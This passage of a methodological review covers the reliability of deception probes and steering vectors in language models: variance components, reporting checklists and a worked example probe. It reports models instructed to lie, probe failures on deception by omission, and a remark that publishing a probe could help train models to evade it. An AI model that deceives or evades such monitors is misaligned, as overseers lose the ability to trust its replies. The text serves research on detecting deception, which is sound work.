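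Unpaired examples should be split roughly evenly between positives and negatives. If both kinds are equally noisy, the error variance is proportional to 1/n₊ + 1/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. Ten positives and 190 negatives therefore give about five times the error variance of 100 of each. Noël warns that severe imbalance could create a false trend with model size, because the noise grows relative to the signal in models with more dimensions. His test of this was inconclusive, since the trend also appeared with balanced sets.

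### How many models?

The number of models affects whether a study can detect a trend across them, although it isn't in the formula for Eρ². Suppose the true correlation between a property and log model size is 0.6. With perfect measurement, a study needs about 20 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Measurement error multiplies the expected correlation by √Eρ². The study then needs about 25 models if Eρ² is 0.80, and about 80 if it is 0.263, the value for OLMo-2 with one wrapper.

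This calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to model size. If a wrapper favours large models, adding more models only makes a false trend look more certain.

### Intervals for the coefficient

Four models give only three degrees of freedom for estimating the differences between models. With normally distributed scores, the 95% confidence interval for the between-model mean square runs from 0.32 to 13.9 times the estimate. With 20 models, the interval runs from 0.58 to 2.1 times the estimate. The estimate of the model variance component is even less certain, because the researcher gets it by subtracting the error mean square from the between-model mean square.

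A large number of test questions doesn't guarantee a precise estimate of reliability. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scored 60,112 responses from six models on four safety benchmarks. The models answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work, for example by splitting a task into parts. One model had no usable results on one benchmark, so the main reliability analysis used the other five models. The reliability coefficient for ranking them on overall safety was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

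The coefficient varied across reasonable analyses. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and 0.37 when Gringras used restricted maximum likelihood to include the sixth model. Expanding to 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would raise the main estimate to 0.51. Gringras concludes that the data don't support using a single overall score to decide whether to deploy a model. The data also don't show that such a score is useless.

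Gringras calculated the interval with a bootstrap that resampled models. Models are the right unit to resample, but a resample of five contains only 3.4 different models on average, so the interval is rough. A parametric bootstrap avoids duplicate models by simulating new studies from the estimated components and recalculating the coefficient for each, but it relies on the assumed distributions. Anand used a parametric bootstrap to estimate how likely a benchmark was to reach 0.80 with unlimited questions and one grader. For one benchmark, the estimated limit was 0.792 and the probability of reaching 0.80 was 41%, so it would have been premature to conclude that the benchmark could not reach 0.80.

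A Bayesian analysis produces many plausible sets of variance components. Calculating the coefficient for each set, as Hardy and Kim did in their D-study, gives an interval. With only four models, the interval depends heavily on the researcher's priors for the components, so it is worth trying several.

Researchers can also report a quantity that doesn't involve σ²(m). Anand recommends the minimum detectable difference,

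1.96√(2σ²(δ))

where σ²(δ) is the relative error variance of the design. Two models' scores have to differ by more than this before the difference stands out from the error. In Anand's data, the interval for this quantity was about ±7%, while the uncertainty in the variance between systems exceeded 100%. A probe study that uses this measure has to include the wrapper-by-model interaction in σ²(δ), which requires at least two wrappers.

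### Crossed wrappers are not independent

Noël calculated a coefficient of 0.257 for his full design when he treated the two framings as crossed facets. Treating the 36 wrappers as a flat list of independent draws raised it to 0.629. (This is higher than the 0.541 projected for unlimited wrappers, so the two figures must come from different estimates of the components.)

The flat analysis is wrong because the 36 wrappers contain only six evaluation framings and six deployment framings. Each evaluation framing appears in six wrappers, so averaging over all 36 divides the variance from the framings' quirks by 6, not 36. Six wrappers that use each framing once have the same average direction as all 36. But applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the average cosine of 0.375 and 36 wrappers would give a reliability of 0.96, when the reliability for six framings per side is 0.70.

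For model scores, let there be n_a evaluation framings and n_b deployment framings, and let σ²(ma) and σ²(mb) be their interactions with the model. Noël shows that the flat analysis omits

(1 − (n_a − 1)/(n_a n_b − 1)) σ²(ma)/n_a + (1 − (n_b − 1)/(n_a n_b − 1)) σ²(mb)/n_b

from the error variance. With six framings per side, each bracket is 1 − 5/35 = 6/7, so the analysis leaves out most of the error from the framings and counts it as differences between models. The omitted amount can't be negative, so the flat coefficient is too optimistic whenever either framing interacts with the model. Researchers can fix this by giving each framing its own terms in the model, and by resampling whole framings rather than wrappers in any bootstrap.

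### The set of models changes the coefficient

A measurement's reliability coefficient can rise without the measurement becoming more precise. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) simulated a grader with a constant error rate of 4.72%. Its reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the graded answers differed in quality. Zhu therefore criticises another paper for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge.

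Adding the small SmolLM2 models to Noël's comparison also raised the coefficient for comparing families, from 0.00002 to 0.640. At 0.640, five wrappers would have seemed enough to reach 0.80. But the coefficient for comparing models within a family rose only from 0.232 to 0.297.

Researchers should choose models that suit the claim before calculating any coefficient. Model families should cover similar size ranges, or the analysis should include size as a separate effect. If the claim concerns the best current models, the sample should contain only those. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, differences between systems made up just 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance on three of the four question sets. A coefficient calculated from old and new models together would be misleading for a claim about the best current ones.

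### Framings that nobody sampled at random

The formulas treat framings as random draws from all the framings that researchers would accept. Noël wrote his framings himself, so his estimates of how many framings a study needs could be too high or too low.

Strict random sampling is impossible because nobody has a list of all acceptable framings. It is enough that the researcher would swap these framings for others of the same kind and has no reason to expect a different result. This assumption is easier to defend if several people write framings independently from one specification, or if the researcher draws them from published studies. Leaving out each framing in turn also shows whether the result depends on one unusual framing.

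Researchers can instead treat the framings as fixed and limit their conclusions to those exact texts. In Kishore's example, treating the three rating models as fixed raised Eρ² from 0.93 to 0.98, but the scores then described only the judgement of those three models.

### Is 0.80 the right target?

The conventional target of 0.80 allows more mistakes than it may seem to. If universe scores and errors are normally distributed, the chance that a study puts two randomly chosen models in the right order is

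1/2 + arcsin(√Eρ²)/π

| Eρ² | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|
| 0.018 | 54% |
| 0.26 | 67% |
| 0.50 | 75% |
| 0.80 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 90% |
| 0.95 | 93% |

At a reliability of 0.80, a study ranks about one pair of models in seven in the wrong order, mostly pairs whose true scores are close. A reliability of 0.50 may be enough for choosing which behaviours to study further, because a follow-up can catch the mistakes. Reliability should be higher in a study that publicly names one model as more deceptive than another. Stanford AIMS Lab uses 0.90 as its example of a target.

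A developer deciding whether to release one model needs to know whether it is on the safe side of a cut-off. The ranking coefficient is the wrong criterion for this, because the reliability of the decision depends on the model's distance from the cut-off and on the absolute error. If errors are normally distributed, a model whose universe score is one standard error from the cut-off will score on the wrong side in 16% of studies, compared with 2% for a model two standard errors away. aiEvalR includes a function that estimates how often repeated measurements would lead to the same decision.

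The version of the dependability index for pass marks isn't the probability of a correct decision. In Zhu's data, it was between 0.54 and 0.68 for a scorer that made no mistakes.

Eρ² can also be near zero because the models barely differ, even when the measurement is very precise. Before adding wrappers to reach 0.80, researchers should decide how large a difference between models would matter and check whether their design could detect it. If the design could detect such a difference and they find none, they can conclude that the models are similar on this measure.

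## What a paper should report

To interpret a reliability coefficient, readers need to know what the researchers varied, what they kept fixed and how they chose their settings. Medical researchers have had a checklist for reporting these details since 2011, and most of it applies to concept directions with little change.

### Guidelines from medicine and psychology

The checklist, the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), has 15 items. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* (Oster, Carney and colleagues, 2013) lists them and applies them to a set of biopsies. Authors who follow the checklist describe the instrument, the subjects and the population of raters they have in mind. They explain how they chose the sample size and whether the raters worked independently. They also give estimates with their uncertainty and, if possible,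 publish the detailed results.

For a concept direction, the extraction procedure is the instrument, and the wordings, examples and graders take the place of raters. To satisfy the item on the rater population, a paper should therefore state which wordings its conclusion covers, which probe papers rarely do.

Oster and colleagues suggest also describing the population that the cases came from and how the experts reached the reference diagnosis. In their study, three pathologists judged each biopsy separately, then discussed the ones they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. A paper on a deception probe should likewise explain how replies were labeled as deceptive or not, because the AUROC is calculated from those labels.

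A complete report can't make up for a poor design. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies* (Gerke, Möller and colleagues, 2018) describes a student who compared a way of imaging arteries with examination under a microscope. Two raters each assessed 2,625 stains under the microscope, but these came from only five vessels in three patients. A third rater did all the imaging, and nobody rated anything twice. The student asked for statistical help after collecting the data, when it was too late to separate the difference between methods from the difference between raters. Gerke and colleagues therefore advise researchers to decide before collecting data which raters the conclusion should cover and how they will analyse the scores. A probe study with thousands of test items but only one wrapper has a similar problem to the student's, because its data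 can't show how much the scores depend on the wrapper.

COSMIN, an initiative on choosing health measurement instruments, has a related tool for judging whether a reliability study is trustworthy. Mokkink, Boers and colleagues (2020) describe it in *COSMIN Risk of Bias tool to assess the quality of studies*. They developed it through three rounds of surveys with 52 experts, and note that it is not a reporting guideline. While preparing the surveys, they tried out existing criteria on three studies that used generalizability theory, and found the research questions too vague to tell whether the designs suited them.

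The tool therefore starts by reconstructing the question from seven elements:

- the instrument's name
- its version
- what it measures
- whether the study estimates reliability or the size of the error
- which parts of the measurement the researchers repeated
- which sources of variation they varied
- which population they studied

A paper should report the population (the object of measurement), the sources of variation (the facets), and which parts of the procedure were repeated. The repeated parts are easy to overlook in work on directions. Resampling examples at a fixed layer tests less than repeating the search for a layer, just as having two doctors read the same scan tests less than scanning the patient twice.

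The tool also grades statistical methods. An intraclass correlation gets the top grade only if the paper describes its formula and the formula fits the design.

Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues are preparing a combined GRRAS-COSMIN guideline, described in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (2026). Their literature review will leave out data on the reliability of automated systems, so the guideline probably won't address problems specific to AI research.

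### What an estimate generalises to

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives advice on AI benchmarks in its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind. In generalizability theory, questions are a fixed facet for benchmark accuracy and a random facet for generalized accuracy.

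According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, the standard deviation over questions divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Evaluators should therefore specify which of the two they are estimating. A probe paper should likewise specify whether its estimate applies only to the wordings tested or to wordings in general.

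A paper should also report its variance decomposition. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about tables and one about logical fallacies. Their results varied more between questions on the table task, and more between repeated attempts at the same question on the fallacy task. Adding questions would therefore improve the precision of the table average more, while repeated runs would be more useful for the fallacy average.

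A paper should also state which sources of error its intervals cover. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for AI agents, publishes intervals that reflect only repeated runs on the same 89 tasks. Those intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When Messing reanalysed the benchmark and also counted variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

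### Proposals for activation research

*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024), an early call for better steering evaluations, asks for test contexts that resemble real use, attention to token probabilities, measures that allow comparison between behaviours, and a baseline. One of its examples uses a vector for corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction. The steered model authorised a change to its programming when given multiple-choice options, but without them it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

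Another vector was meant to make the model short-sighted. The steered model assigned a probability of 0.39 to both the short-sighted word "immediate" and the far-sighted word "latter". The sampled reply looked far-sighted, which suggested that steering had failed, but another random seed could easily have produced the opposite reply. Pres and colleagues didn't fully meet their own first requirement, because they measured the probability the steered model assigned to replies written by GPT-4 instead of grading the steered model's own replies. Grading a model's own free text has since become common.

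Later proposals add stricter controls. The checklist in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) includes a comparison with raising the logit of the target answer directly. If raising the logit works equally well, the vector may only favour a label, as the letter-based vectors of Gao and colleagues did. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares steering vectors with directions built the same way but with randomised signs, similar to the scrambled directions used for probes.

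Noël recommends publishing the score for every wrapper, the score of a content-free direction with its spread, and all the pipeline choices. A single summary score would hide the variation between wrappers, which was the main problem in his study. He could do his reanalysis only because Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek had released their files. Even so, he had to work out three unstated conventions to reproduce three of four published values to within 0.002. He also found two released score files that had layers and items in the opposite order from the other files. The sign of a published trend depends on which order is right, and nobody could have discovered this from the paper alone.

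Said and colleagues recommend reporting split-half agreement along with the division of topics, the rule for choosing a layer, and the limit on overlap with sentence length. The division matters because agreement in their data often varied widely from one division to another. When no layer met the overlap limit, they reported the result as unavailable instead of relaxing the limit.

Deception probes need a further check on the training labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied a game in which a model should tell an ally a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true answer is always the answer the game calls for, so a probe trained only on these could be detecting either. On a Gemma model that always lied to rivals, such probes had an AUROC for the truth of 0.006 in conversations with rivals. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation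 scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true answer was still recoverable, and the low score wasn't evidence that the model had hidden it. The second set of probes also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the improvement.

A paper should list any other labels that coincide with the intended one in the training data. It should also state whether a comparison uses one frozen probe or a probe refitted for each condition. Across 14 system prompts for one Llama model, Jayabahu's refitted probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000.

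A paper should state whether a detector's false-alarm rate applies to single turns, whole transcripts or some other unit. In *AgentDecept*, the 2% false-alarm rate applies to single turns of an agent's work, but the detection rate applies to whole transcripts. If false alarms were independent across turns, a harmless transcript of 20 turns would have a 33% chance of triggering at least one.

Li and colleagues propose a "Validity Card" for measures based on text embeddings. The accompanying protocol includes a definition of the concept, a list of nuisance factors, and clear examples, clear non-examples and borderline cases of the concept. Borderline cases would be especially useful when the concept is deception, because researchers may disagree about whether omissions and half-truths count.

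### A reporting list

The following list combines these guidelines and proposals. Requirements marked "Synthesis" follow from generalizability theory and the evidence on directions, but none of the guidelines above includes them for concept directions. The division into two levels is also a synthesis.

| Item | Small paper | Result that informs a safety decision | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and object | What the score describes, and where the claim should hold | Also the smallest difference that would change the decision | Mokkink and colleagues; Keller and colleagues |
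| Facets | Which are sampled and which are fixed, with the number of levels of each | Also wordings from several independent writers | GRRAS; synthesis for the writers |
| Selection and labels | The rule and data behind each chosen layer, strength and threshold; dropped cases; coinciding labels | Also a plan published before the final data collection | Said and colleagues; Jayabahu; synthesis for the plan |
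| Variance components | Optional | All components, with intervals | Synthesis |
| Eρ² or Φ | Optional | The value for the design used, with its formula and interval | Synthesis |
| Agreement of directions | Cosine between halves, with what was kept apart, and between wordings | The same for new examples and wordings | Said and colleagues; Noël |
| Distribution of effects | Score for every wording; share of reversals; for a detector, detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate | Also results for each kind of case in realistic use, and for each grader | Noël; Pres and colleagues; Tan and colleagues |
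| Controls | Scrambled directions; unsteered model or words-only classifier | Also cases in which surface cues mislead | Noël; Pres and colleagues; Devbunova |
| Release | Prompts, vectors and scores | Also code, and a rerun by another team | GRRAS; Noël; synthesis for the rerun |

Variance components and coefficients are optional for a small paper because three or four wordings can't give precise estimates of them. If the authors release every score, other researchers can pool results from several papers and estimate the components later.

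### The short version filled in

This example is invented, including all its numbers. A team has built a deception probe for one chat model with 8 billion parameters.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and object | The probe ranks this model's replies by how deceptive they are. The object is the reply. The claim covers customer-service chats in English. |
| Facets | Sampled: 30 topics with four contrast pairs each, and four wordings of the honest and deceptive instructions, all by the same team. Fixed: the model, averaging over the reply's tokens, and the difference of means. |
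| Selection | Layer 14 had the highest split-half agreement on ten topics. The directions come from the other 20. The threshold comes from 1,000 separate honest replies. |
| Labels | Two people checked 430 test replies against the facts in the prompt. The team dropped 30 on which they disagreed, which left 200 deceptive and 200 honest replies. In training, every false reply followed an instruction to deceive. No test prompt contained one. |
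| Agreement of directions | 0.62 between halves with no topics in common. 0.41 on average between wordings. |
| Distribution of effects | AUROC was 0.86, 0.85, 0.83 and 0.71 for the four wordings, and 0.87 for their average direction. With a threshold set for 1% false alarms per reply, the average direction caught 94 of 200 deceptive replies (47%, interval 40% to 54%). For deception by omission, AUROC was 0.47 and the probe caught 1 of 40 replies. |
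| Controls | 200 scrambled directions had an average AUROC of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.08. A classifier that used only the words scored 0.66. |
| Release | All prompts, directions, labels and scores. |

If an abstract gave only the AUROC of 0.87, readers would not learn that the probe fails on omissions. The test set has 40 replies for each of five kinds of deception, so the AUROC for the other four kinds averages 0.97. A company might find this probe useful for detecting outright lies but should not use it to detect omissions.

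The 30 dropped replies listed in the entry on labels were probably the hardest to classify, so the AUROC is likely higher than it would be in ordinary use. The interval for the detection rate doesn't include variation between wordings, and the rate would presumably be much lower for the wording with an AUROC of 0.71.

Readers can also use the entries to plan the next study. With an average cosine of 0.41 between wordings, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.74 for the average of four wordings and 0.81 for six. Two more wordings would raise the direction's reliability above 0.80, if the new ones resemble the first four.

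### Objections to a reporting standard

Cost is a weak objection for probes, since a study like Noël's takes only a few hours on one graphics card. Steering studies cost more because every additional vector or wording requires new replies, and grading them costs money. A pilot can reduce this cost. In one of Messing's applications, a sample one-eighth the size of the full run led to the same broad advice about the design.

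Human labour may be the larger expense, because several people have to write framings and others have to label replies. Releasing everything can also be impossible or unwise. Noël did not redistribute the benchmark's questions, so anyone repeating the scoring has to get them from the original source. A developer might reasonably keep a deception probe private if publishing it would help others train models to evade it. In that case, an outside auditor could check the files.

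A more serious objection is that checklists may not improve practice. Oster and colleagues cite research showing that formal guidelines improve the quality of reporting. But Pittelkow and colleagues, who found 1,557 citations of the main GRRAS publication in a July 2025 search, still describe confusion between reliability and agreement, and errors in applying and reporting the methods. Wide citation of a guideline therefore doesn't guarantee good practice, although we can't tell from this how much worse practice would be without the guideline.

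Complete reporting also doesn't make a study good. In *Smartphone-Based 3D Surface Imaging for Breast Anthropometry, Symmetry Assessment, and Volumetry*, two reviewers scored each study from 0 to 2 on each GRRAS item, and the review warns readers not to treat the totals as a measure of bias. A probe paper could likewise report every item on the list and still have a worthless probe, though readers could then see why it was worthless. To improve the study itself, researchers have to use the list while they can still change the design, as Gerke and colleagues advise.

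Finally, authors and reviewers may treat a high coefficient as proof that a measurement is reliable. If journals required an Eρ² of 0.80, researchers could reach it by choosing very different models, using nearly identical wordings or trying several designs and publishing the best. Messing calculated the gain from this last tactic on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by votes. A developer who submitted 27 versions of a model and published only the best would gain an expected 41 rating points if one language model with one prompt did the judging. With three judges and five prompts, the gain would be 7 points.

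Averaging over more conditions therefore makes selective reporting less rewarding, but researchers can still choose convenient models or wordings, so the list has no pass mark. Méloux and colleagues likewise said that principled thresholds for circuits would need wider discussion. Until researchers agree on thresholds for directions, papers should report a coefficient with its variance components, the controls, and the size of the error in the score's units.
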